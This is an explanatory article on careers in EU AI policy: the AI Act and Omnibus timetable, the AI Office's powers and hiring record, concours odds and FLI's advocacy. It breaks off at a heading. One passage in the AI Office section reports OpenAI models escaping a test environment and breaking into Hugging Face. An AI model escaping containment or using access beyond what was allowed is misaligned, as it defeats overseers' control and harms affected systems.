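# Careers in EU AI policy and the debate over working in Brussels

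## The AI Act, the AI Office and who gives the career advice

People who work in EU AI policy write, negotiate, enforce or try to influence the European Union's rules on artificial intelligence. Most of these jobs are in Brussels, and their main subject is the AI Act, a law that came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The most often mentioned employer is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots). Since 2019, and more insistently since 2023, a loose group of writers has urged people who worry about advanced AI to take such jobs. Others think the same people would do more good in Washington.

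### How the EU makes a law, and who works on it

The Commission, the EU's executive, has 27 commissioners, one from each member state. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose a law. The proposal then goes to the Parliament, which voters elect every five years, and to the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Each can amend the text, and both must agree on the same version before it becomes law. They usually settle their differences in "trilogues", closed negotiations in which the Commission also takes part.

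The AI Act took this route. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, and it mainly concerned how people use AI. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then came as a surprise. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the Parliament's draft of June 2023 as the first to take full account of general-purpose models. Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, resisted the Parliament's approach that autumn, and the model rules were among the most disputed points. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The part of the law that most concerns people worried about advanced AI therefore took shape after the Commission's proposal, while the Parliament and the governments were amending it.

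Staff do most of this work, in quite different roles. Commission officials mostly work in policy departments called directorates-general, which are divided into units, each with its own subject and head. They draft proposals and guidelines, and in some fields they also enforce the rules. Each commissioner also has a cabinet, a small team of political advisers who steer the departments for the commissioner. In the Parliament, members employ assistants, who draft amendments and prepare negotiations, and the political groups and committees have their own advisers. An assistant to a member who leads on a bill can have a lot of influence. Gstrein and colleagues cite Kai Zenner, head of office to the German member Axel Voss, to explain what the Parliament wanted from the model rules in 2023.

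The Council's staff are mostly national civil servants. Officials in a ministry in Paris or Warsaw write their country's position, and colleagues in Brussels argue for it in working parties. Those colleagues work at the country's permanent representation, which is roughly an embassy to the EU. Someone can therefore have a career in EU AI policy without working for an EU institution.

### What the AI Act requires

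One half of the Act governs uses of AI and sorts them by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that the law bans, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The next tier is high-risk uses, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Most of the Act's text deals with this tier, and providers of these systems must meet requirements such as risk management, data and documentation standards. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter disclosure duties, and most other AI carries no specific duties.

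A model that can write code, answer medical questions and draft a contract does not fit a scheme that classifies AI by use, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider, meaning a company that puts such a model on the EU market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The Act sets further rules for the most capable models because they may pose systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from such models. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The European Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can change the threshold as technology advances.

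Four duties follow, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page reproduces from the Act:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

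These risks are close to those that the career advice is about. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, harmful manipulation of people, and dangers to fundamental rights. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. Article 55 covers risks that arise during development, but only for models that fall under the definition.

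An instruction to "assess and mitigate" leaves companies to decide how, and the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 gives more detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs and follows the Code can use it to show compliance until a formal European standard exists, while one that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

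Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code of practice, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Much of what a leading developer has to do in practice is therefore set out in a text that experts and officials can revise without a new law, which is one reason technical people might want to be involved.

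### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

Legislators have already changed the Act once. The Digital Omnibus on AI is a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Parliament adopted its opening position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* records, and negotiators struck a deal on 7 May. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The timetable now looks like this:

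| Date | What starts to apply | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight prohibited practices | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None (new ban) |
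| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by content generators already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

The official reason for the delays, given in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), also cites sustained pressure from industry. It advises companies to treat the changes mainly as extra time, not as a material relaxation.

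That is a reasonable description of the dates, but it understates some of the other changes. Legislators moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into separate product rules. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so fewer systems count as high-risk. They also softened the duty to make staff literate in AI, so a company must now support its employees' learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

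The Omnibus barely changed the half of the AI Act that covers general-purpose models. It makes 43 numbered amendments to the Act, and none of them alters the 10^25 presumption, the duties in Article 55 or the fines for model providers. Legislators did remove the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act. The Commission must instead publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and providers can rely on a code it finds adequate. Anyone who says the Omnibus dismantles the EU's AI law, or who dismisses it as housekeeping, should specify which half of the law they mean.

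The package strengthened the AI Office in one respect. The Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which would normally include a developer's own chatbot, and for AI within very large online platforms and search engines. EU legislators also required in the Act that the Office have "adequate resources", subject to the ordinary budget procedure. In the preamble, which is not binding, they called for enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

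### The AI Office and its powers

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, and the Act's references to the Office are legally references to the Commission. The Office's staff can build a case against a developer, but the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs. Two of the units matter most for this debate. The Regulation and Compliance unit works on applying the Act uniformly and contributes to investigations and sanctions. The AI Safety unit concentrates on identifying the systemic risks of very capable models, as EUbusiness reported when the Commission announced the structure. Together they held about half of the Office's 145 staff in July 2026. The other four units cover AI and robotics research, innovation and policy coordination,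 AI for societal good, and health and life science. A good part of the Office therefore exists to promote AI, and a job there may have nothing to do with safety.

Since August 2025, the Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with model providers, and the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as its "first tool of choice". If the dialogues fail, the law now allows the Commission to take stronger steps. It can demand documents and information, and the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can also require access to a model to evaluate it. It can order the provider to reduce a risk or, as a last resort, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall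 it.

Others can prompt the AI Office to act. National authorities can ask it to enforce the rules, companies that build products on a model can complain about the model's provider, and the scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to a risk.

The European Commission's *Article 101* text caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must hear the provider and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The 7% (or €35 million) figure that often appears in discussions of the Act applies to prohibited practices. It comes from Article 99, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints on its *CHAPTER XII* page. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the 3% ceiling is €1.5 billion and the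 7% ceiling is €3.5 billion.

Since the Omnibus, the AI Office can itself apply the Article 99 penalties to the AI systems it supervises. The same developer could therefore face the 7% ceiling if its chatbot broke one of the bans and the 3% ceiling if it neglected the systemic risks of the underlying model.

### The Brussels effect

Most of the companies that build the most capable models are American. The Act applies to them if they sell or offer a model in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters. Some people hope it will also change what these companies do elsewhere, which is usually called the Brussels effect, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford.

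The Brussels effect can work in two ways. Companies may apply EU rules everywhere because running one version of a product is simpler than running two (the de facto effect), or other governments may copy the rules into their own law (the de jure effect). Gstrein and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many EU representatives hoped the AI Act would repeat what happened with data protection, where the EU became the standard-setter. They thought the Act seemed bound to become a global benchmark, but that its success would depend on effective enforcement, which had not yet begun.

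### Who gives the advice

Much of the career advice comes from people in or near effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them regard advanced AI as one of the largest risks to humanity. Anyone can post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, so its advice on Brussels reflects the views of individuals rather than an official position.

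80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of the same movement, publishes free career research, in recent years focused on AI. Its name is the rough number of hours in a working life. This kind of advice relies on two ideas. Career capital means the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs possible. Counterfactual impact is the difference a person makes compared with whoever would otherwise have had the job, so taking a post that has fifty equally good applicants may do less good than the job title suggests.

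The advice divides into three positions. Some writers want people to work inside the institutions, above all in the AI Office, because officials decide how the law works in practice. Others prefer think tanks and campaign groups, where people can criticise the institutions publicly and press for changes that an official could not. 80,000 Hours is among those who expect the United States government to matter most, because the leading AI developers are based in its jurisdiction. The choice depends heavily on the Brussels effect, since a person who doubts it has a reason to favour Washington however good the jobs in Brussels are.

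## The case for a job inside the EU institutions

The case for working inside the EU institutions starts with how much officials still have to settle after a law like the AI Act passes. In October 2023, two months before negotiators reached a deal on the Act, advocates on the EA Forum argued that there would be opportunities for influence for years. They said people would still have to write the technical standards and set up enforcement, in bodies that would probably be short of money and skilled staff. They were right about the timing, since both tasks were still under way in 2026.

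The anonymous post *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024) called the AI Office "overall the largest opportunity for impact" and urged readers to join as soon as the Office opened, because early choices would shape later ones. The author hoped recruits would steer the Office's attention towards the most severe risks and the largest developers. That June, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, made a similar case in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024), and added that a growing office would offer chances to move into leadership.

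The fullest case for working inside the EU institutions is *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, which a few current and former Commission staff posted in February 2026. They use a framework common in effective altruism, which favours problems that are important, tractable (one more person can make progress) and neglected (few others are trying). On importance, they point out that the AI Act is the only comprehensive AI law in any major jurisdiction, and that the AI Office helps to write the rules it enforces. They overstate the case when they write that every company offering a frontier model in the EU needs to follow the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

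Much of the case for working in the EU institutions concerns farm animals, pandemic preparedness and foreign aid rather than AI. This matters to someone considering a whole career in the Commission, because an official who never reaches the AI Office might still do useful work elsewhere.

### Why a junior official might have influence

Senior politicians set the direction of a law but rarely have time for its details. *AI policy careers in the EU*, an early EA Forum guide based on interviews, reports that only two or three fairly junior officers may draft a given piece of legislation. *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by EU staff from experience, similarly says that officials often have wide discretion over how to spend money and over technical elements of a law, such as which evaluations AI companies must run or which species a ban on cages should cover first. In some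 posts, an official has almost sole control of a chapter of a proposal, or of tens of millions of euros a year.

Such posts are rare, and the same staff write that "most jobs in the Commission are fairly low impact". In their view, influence depends much less on seniority than on being in the right unit at the right time. Outsiders find it hard to tell which units those are, and a person's first unit tends to shape their later jobs. The staff therefore strongly recommend talking to insiders before choosing. They add that the influential units are often no harder to get into than others, because most applicants are looking for something else.

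They also argue that a recruit has more counterfactual impact in the Commission than at an effective altruist organisation, where the runner-up for a job probably wants much the same things as the person who gets it. The runner-up for a Commission job would probably have quite different priorities, so they count nearly everything the recruit does differently as a gain. They guess that about two dozen people in all the EU institutions share their motives, while the Commission alone employs around 32,000 people.

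### How far to believe it

Nearly all of this evidence is testimony from insiders, and people who recommend their own employer are likely to think the work there matters. The February 2026 post doesn't name any junior official who changed an AI rule. A commenter in Brussels supports the general claim with second-hand stories of officials who, after less than four years in the Commission, decided how to distribute millions in development aid. Still, the accounts agree over several years, and the staff volunteer that most of the jobs don't matter much. It is reasonable to believe that some junior officials have a lot of influence, but it is much less clear how often a newcomer becomes one of them.

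Officials may have less discretion over AI than over less political issues. The Commission staff say discretion is greatest over decisions that are not overtly political, and AI has become very political. A reader of the early guide observed that commissioners' cabinets were already following the AI file closely, which leaves the departments less discretion.

Politics can undo officials' work. In 2023, after farmers protested, the Commission dropped an animal-welfare reform in the final steps of the process. The reform would have banned cages for about 300 million animals. The staff reply that senior policymakers probably had a good deal of choice about how to respond to the protests. That may be true, but it only shows the value of holding a senior post. An official in the AI Office probably has the most freedom on questions that few politicians follow, such as how to test a model for dangerous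 capabilities, and the least on whether to fine an American company.

The counterfactual argument also looks weaker in the AI Safety unit than in the rest of the Commission. The unit's early recruits included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a news report from autumn 2025. So the runner-up for a job there may well worry about the same risks. Many of the estimated two dozen like-minded officials may also already work on AI, since the staff think most of their cause areas have only one or two each.

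One commenter disputes that idealistic people are scarce in EU jobs outside AI, saying that the health and environment departments have employed many of them for decades. The commenter also warns that those who move to less sympathetic departments can face friction that amounts to harassment.

### The ways in

Nearly all of these jobs require EU citizenship. The most direct route to the AI Office is one of its own calls for contract agents, who are Commission employees on fixed-term contracts. The latest call, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), was published in July and covers about 40 posts over 2027, mainly in the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit. The Commission was looking for lawyers, operations staff, paralegals and technology specialists, a broad category that includes people who test models, study how they work internally,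 secure them against theft or forecast their capabilities.

Applicants needed thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory level in a second. Lawyers also needed a master's degree and two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years. Candidates could apply once they had registered for the CAST, a multiple-choice exam, but they have to pass it before the Commission can hire them. Applications closed on 8 September. The Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment because the funding depended on budgets that the EU had yet to agree.

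The Blue Book traineeship, a paid five-month placement in a Commission unit, is the usual first step for younger people. *EAs interested in EU policy*, a 2023 guide by a former trainee, explains that applicants need a degree and very good knowledge of two official EU languages. Between 2019 and 2022, about 7.5% of applicants got a place. National quotas made the rate vary widely, from 5.9% for Italians to 31.6% for Estonians.

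*More EAs should consider working for the EU* gives one staff author's estimate that only about 10–20% of trainees manage to stay on, though most want to. Combined with the odds of getting a traineeship, this means a single application gives an average applicant roughly a 1% chance of a longer job somewhere in the Commission. People can reapply, and a year or two of work experience helps, as does a background in law, economics or a technical field. The traineeship remains attractive because the Commission never advertises most temporary jobs publicly, and trainees hear about them.

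Working for a member of the European Parliament avoids the risk of landing in the wrong unit, since applicants can approach a member who works on AI. Members usually have two or three assistants. *AI policy careers in the EU* reports, based on anecdotes, that many advisers in these offices got their jobs within four years of graduating. However, advisers have little room for further promotion.

The last route is the concours, the competitive exam for permanent officials. Any EU citizen with a bachelor's degree could enter the 2026 competition at AD5, the entry grade for graduates. The rewards are much better than on the other Commission routes:

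| Route | Approximate monthly pay | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Book traineeship | €1,300 (2023 figure) | 5 months |
| Contract agent | €3,000–4,000 after tax | Usually 1 year at first, 6 at most |
| Permanent official (AD5) | From €6,000 after tax | For life |

The contract-agent figure is for a typical former trainee. AI Office postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, as Transformer found.

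### The odds of a permanent post

Successful candidates in the concours go on a reserve list from which the institutions can recruit, so they don't get a job straight away. When the 2026 competition opened, *More EAs should consider working for the EU* noted that the list would have 1,490 places, up from 147 in 2019. It assumed about 25,000 applicants, as in 2019, and its guess was that the institutions would hire about a third of the people on the list. That works out at a 2% chance of a job, though it warned that the number of applicants would probably be substantially higher.

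The EU's personnel selection office (EPSO) counted 174,727 applicants (*AD5 Graduates*, 2026), seven times higher than the 2019 figure reported by Euronews (2026).

| | 2019 | 2026, as the staff assumed | 2026, actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 22,644 | 25,000 | 174,727 |
| Places on the reserve list | 147 | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| Chance of reaching the list | 0.65% | 6% | 0.85% |
| Share of the list hired | Most | One third (a guess) | One third (a guess) |
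| Chance of a job | Up to 0.65% | 2% | 0.28% |

An average applicant's chance of a job is therefore about 1 in 350. If the guess of one third is right, this is worse than in 2019, even though the list is ten times as long. Some applicants won't turn up, but EU Training, a company that prepares candidates, expects well over 120,000 to take part (*EPSO's AD5 Dilemma*). With exactly 120,000, the chance would be about 1 in 240. A candidate who prepares seriously should do better than average, but a place on the list is far from a guarantee of a job in the AI Office, because any EU institution can recruit from it.

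Other exams may better suit people who want to work on AI. Specialist competitions ask for a particular degree and some years of experience, so they attract fewer candidates. The Commission also runs internal competitions, which people on temporary contracts can enter. The 2026 one for AD5 generalists had 100 reserve places, according to EU Training. A contract at the AI Office can't last more than six years, but it can lead to a permanent post through these internal competitions.

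### The AI Office's hiring record

The advice to join early assumed that the AI Office would hire quickly. At the start of 2024, the Commission told governments that it needed about 100 people and that the EU's 2021–2027 budget plan contained no extra money for them (Euronews, 2024). By May, the Commission planned to have 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80 of them (Kroet, 2024). It hoped to fill those posts by the end of 2025.

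The Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to reach about 160 by the end of the year by recruiting another 35, but it fell short. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told a member of the Parliament in June 2026 that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. The latest full count, which a Commission official gave Soares in July, is 145, with 38 people in AI Safety and 34 in Regulation and Compliance. The Office therefore reached its originally planned size at most about half a year late, but its workload and plans had grown in the meantime.

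The Office may add more posts. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) says it is expanding by 38 people, but Soares reports that the Commission has only proposed those posts. They may largely be the same as the 40 or so posts in the July call, which still depended on the budget.

Two of the most important jobs in the AI Office stayed empty for a long time. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, the safety unit had no head from the Office's launch in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy. The search for a lead scientific adviser took even longer. The Commission opened it to outsiders after finding nobody suitable among its own staff and those of other EU institutions, according to MLex's *EU search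 for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*. By the time enforcement began in August 2026, it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling systems that behave partly at random.

These delays probably made other hiring harder. In 2024, Petropoulos and Reddel warned in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Office would struggle to attract technical staff without a well-qualified adviser.

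Transformer describes several other obstacles. AI Office salaries are good by most standards, and EU staff pay little tax, but technical workers at the leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The citizenship rule shrinks an already small pool of experts, many of whom prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels. There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this is an implicit political wish rather than a formal rule.

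The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, has grown much faster than the AI Office. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, which was roughly twice as many people as the whole AI Office. It began with £100 million, against €46.5 million for the AI Office. It can also pay more than normal civil service rates and recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. But the institute has no equivalent law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on research while many of their counterparts in Brussels handle compliance. Someone who mainly wants to study dangerous capabilities may be better off in London, but the chance to use legal powers over developers is a reason to choose Brussels.

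### Whether the shortage is a reason to apply

How much another applicant helps depends on what causes the shortage. If the AI Office has money for a post but can't find anyone good enough, a qualified applicant adds capacity it would otherwise lack. The search for a scientific adviser seems to fit this description, since Euronews (2025) found the post still unfilled in May 2025 despite dozens of applications. If the budget is the limit, another applicant only changes who gets the job. The shortage therefore gives people who can evaluate advanced models, particularly those willing to take a large pay cut, a much stronger reason to apply than it gives policy generalists, who are not scarce.

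A more serious worry is that the Office is too small to do its job, however good its recruits are. Five members of the Parliament wrote to the Commission in May 2026 that the Office's staffing did not match its tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). One of them, Axel Voss, had earlier called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone, but in July 2026 those units had 72. The Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

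Some problems are legal, and recruits can't solve them. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the AI Office could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting on this point.

However, the Office can still act. Mätzler reports that its formal requests for information in August included additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent safety incidents. A small team can send such questions, but checking the answers requires people who can test the models, and one more technical recruit would probably make the most difference there.

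## The case for think tanks and advocacy in Brussels

Think tanks publish research and proposals about EU law, and advocacy groups press officials and politicians to adopt particular rules. Many organisations in Brussels do both. People who worry about advanced AI can work on the AI Act there without joining an EU institution.

The main attraction of think tanks and advocacy groups is freedom. An advocate's job includes publicly saying when a draft law is too weak, which a Commission official can't do. People who work outside the institutions can also choose an employer that works on the risks they care about, whereas a Commission recruit may be placed in a unit that deals with something else. Hiring is simpler too, because there is no concours or reserve list and an employer can fill a post as soon as it has the money. According to European Policy Jobs, a job-listing site, some think-tank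 research posts are open to people without EU citizenship, though they still need the right to work in Belgium.

These jobs can also build career capital. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people who run AI safety organisations described whom they struggle to hire, including people with policy experience and European citizens who know the field. They thought one to three years of policy experience was enough to start making a difference, and strongly advised applicants to publish their work. Publishing is easier at a think tank than in the Commission, where junior officials' names rarely appear on their drafts.

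### The Future of Life Institute and the AI Act

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, just after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its first two employees there were Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk, a policy researcher.

The Commission's proposal left out general-purpose AI. According to Schyns's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission saw no need to define such systems because the law would regulate only high-risk uses. In August 2021, FLI published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*. According to a reading note from a digital-ethics site in Utrecht, the paper urged legislators to account for future risks as well as present ones, and cited the language model GPT-3, which often linked Muslims with violence. That November, Slovenia, which then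 chaired the Council, added an article on general-purpose systems to the draft.

FLI's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, put general-purpose systems first. Two months later, FLI proposed legal wording in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The proposal would have required developers to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and have an outside body assess each system before release. FLI argued that a flaw in one model could spread to hundreds of products, and that the small European companies building those products could not find or fix it.

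In December 2022, the governments in the Council left it to the Commission to work out the rules for general-purpose AI later. In July 2023, as the final negotiations began, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) asked legislators to settle the rules in the Act itself. When negotiators considered exempting foundation models (roughly, what the Act now calls general-purpose models), FLI's *Protect the EU AI Act* warned that voluntary codes could make the law "a paper tiger".

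FLI got part of what it wanted:

| What FLI asked for in 2023 | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose AI in the law itself | Yes |
| The same duties for all general-purpose systems | Basic duties for all models, further duties only for the most capable |
| Assessment by an outside body | No; developers evaluate their own models, though the voluntary Code of Practice covers external evaluation |
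| "Know-your-customer" checks on companies that build on a model | No |
| An AI Office, as a new EU agency | An AI Office inside the Commission |

It is harder to say how much of this was FLI's doing. The Future of Life Institute (2024) says it played "a central role" in deliberations on how the Act treats risks from AI. Its staff page, *Risto Uuk*, credits Uuk with helping shape the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk.

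The best independent support is a Politico report from November 2022, which NEWS.am summarises. It found that FLI influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act, and that most people thought it had been effective. Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser to Axel Voss, called its staff pragmatic and praised their legal and technical expertise, but thought they sometimes worried too much about technology. According to the report, Google and Microsoft argued against FLI and lost. Three months later, Schyns described the delay in regulating general-purpose AI as a win for the same companies.

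Other forces pushed in the same direction as FLI. The Dutch organisation ALLAI also warned against leaving general-purpose AI out, and France proposed requirements for it in 2022, when it chaired the Council. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter in the Commission, as saying that the later release of ChatGPT created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios". The essay, which is hostile to the Act, also mentions FLI's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The letter may have affected the politics more than any of the position papers did, but a policy researcher could not have planned for that effect.

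FLI seems to have helped keep general-purpose AI on the agenda before ChatGPT, when few other people in Brussels worked on it. None of these accounts shows that the final rules would have been different without FLI.

### The companies on the other side

FLI had three people in Brussels in late 2022, and the companies it argued against had far more. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the meetings about AI that members of the Parliament and senior Commission officials had reported:

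| Who held the meetings | Meetings on AI | With industry | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Parliament, to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 56% | 13% |
| Members of the Parliament, 2023 (to October) | 277 | 67% | About 10% |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 (to autumn) | 97 | 87% | 12% |

The first row comes from Schyns and the others from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, which also reports that the tech sector's lobbying budgets rose from €97 million to €113 million in two years. The group later put the corporate share of the Commission's meetings in 2023 at 78%.

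Google had 28 of the 1,012 meetings in the first row, more than anyone else. FLI was not in the top ten, where the lowest entries had nine each. But most members didn't have to report their meetings, and no assistants had to. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists prefer to see assistants and advisers, because they "do the drafting". Both FLI and the companies could have had good access that these figures don't capture.

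The companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever adapted a model for a particular use, rather than on the original developer. During the final negotiations, Microsoft asked governments to remove references to independent experts, which conflicted with FLI's request for outside assessment. Meta sent the governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

Two much smaller European companies may have done more to weaken the model rules. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Mistral AI, a French developer with 22 employees, met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after it started. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It argued that the law should regulate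 uses of AI but not the models, and the German government adopted the same position.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, treats the outcome as a victory for the companies. The deal dropped most of the duties that the Parliament had proposed for foundation models, but it kept binding rules even though France, Germany and Italy had reportedly opposed any regulation of these models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

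Mistral's success suggests that a small team can have a lot of influence if a national government takes its side. This is a reason to work in national capitals as well as in Brussels, though a young researcher at a think tank rarely has a former minister to make the introductions. FLI tried to work in both. In *AMA*, a January 2022 question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, Brakel and Uuk named five governments they had engaged with, including France's, but said their team was too small to cover many more.

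Companies kept lobbying over the Code of Practice. In early 2025, Meta called a draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper that Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes. FLI's part in the Code is unclear. The key documents on its project page, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, include November 2024 feedback on the scientific panel but nothing on the Code. Other outside groups did contribute. Francesca Sheeka, for example, worked on the Code at the nonprofit SaferAI before joining the Talos Network, a training organisation.

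The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now spends some of its effort on explaining and supporting enforcement. Its *Manifesto for the 2024-2029 European Commission* (2024) called for proper resources for the AI Office. In 2026, FLI researcher Eliška Andrš wrote a guide to the Commission's powers over model providers.

Advocates have also had to defend what they won, and they don't always succeed. In the statement *EU* (2026), Amnesty International and eight other groups urged legislators to reject the Digital Omnibus deal of May 2026, but the amendments became law in July. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU tech rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*.

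### Risto Uuk and the EU AI Act Newsletter

After a bachelor's degree in Tallinn and a master's in philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics, Uuk worked on AI's economic future for the World Economic Forum and on trustworthy AI for the European Commission. He also supported research on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. He joined FLI in 2021 and now heads its European policy and research, and he sits on the Estonian government's AI advisory board.

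Risto Uuk is probably best known for the EU AI Act Newsletter, which summarises news and analysis about the law every two weeks. Its archive dates issue 81 to July 2025, which suggests, at that pace, that it began in about 2022. Later issues in 2025 covered a tool for whistleblowers, efforts to speed up technical standards and doubts about whether OpenAI's GPT-5 complied with the Act. Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk* page lists over 45,000 subscribers, and FLI's more recent figure is over 50,000.

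The companion website, artificialintelligenceact.eu, is older than the newsletter. Uuk announced it on the EA Forum as a resource for the general public and for people who follow the law closely. It contains the text of the Act, a tool for browsing it, and a tool for companies to check which duties apply to them. Tech Policy Press describes the site as one of the top results in a search for the AI Act.

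A readership this large shows that people find the newsletter useful, and it has surely helped Uuk's reputation. It doesn't show how many readers are officials, or whether the newsletter changed any of their decisions. Better evidence would be a case where an official first learned of a problem from the newsletter and then acted on it. The newsletter may also do good that is hard to trace, by giving small organisations information that large companies pay their own staff to collect.

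In the 2022 question-and-answer session, Uuk said he thought the biggest bottleneck was that very few people worked on the issues FLI cared about, followed by a lack of research that was both forward-looking and practical. Asked whether the EU mattered enough, he replied that he was very well placed to work there, and that "many other Europeans would be much better placed to work on this" than to try to become Americans. He thought the neglect of EU policy made the work worthwhile even if other regions mattered more in absolute terms.

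The point about personal fit still holds, but the one about neglect is weaker than in 2022, partly because organisations such as Talos have since brought many more people into the field.

### The Talos Fellowship

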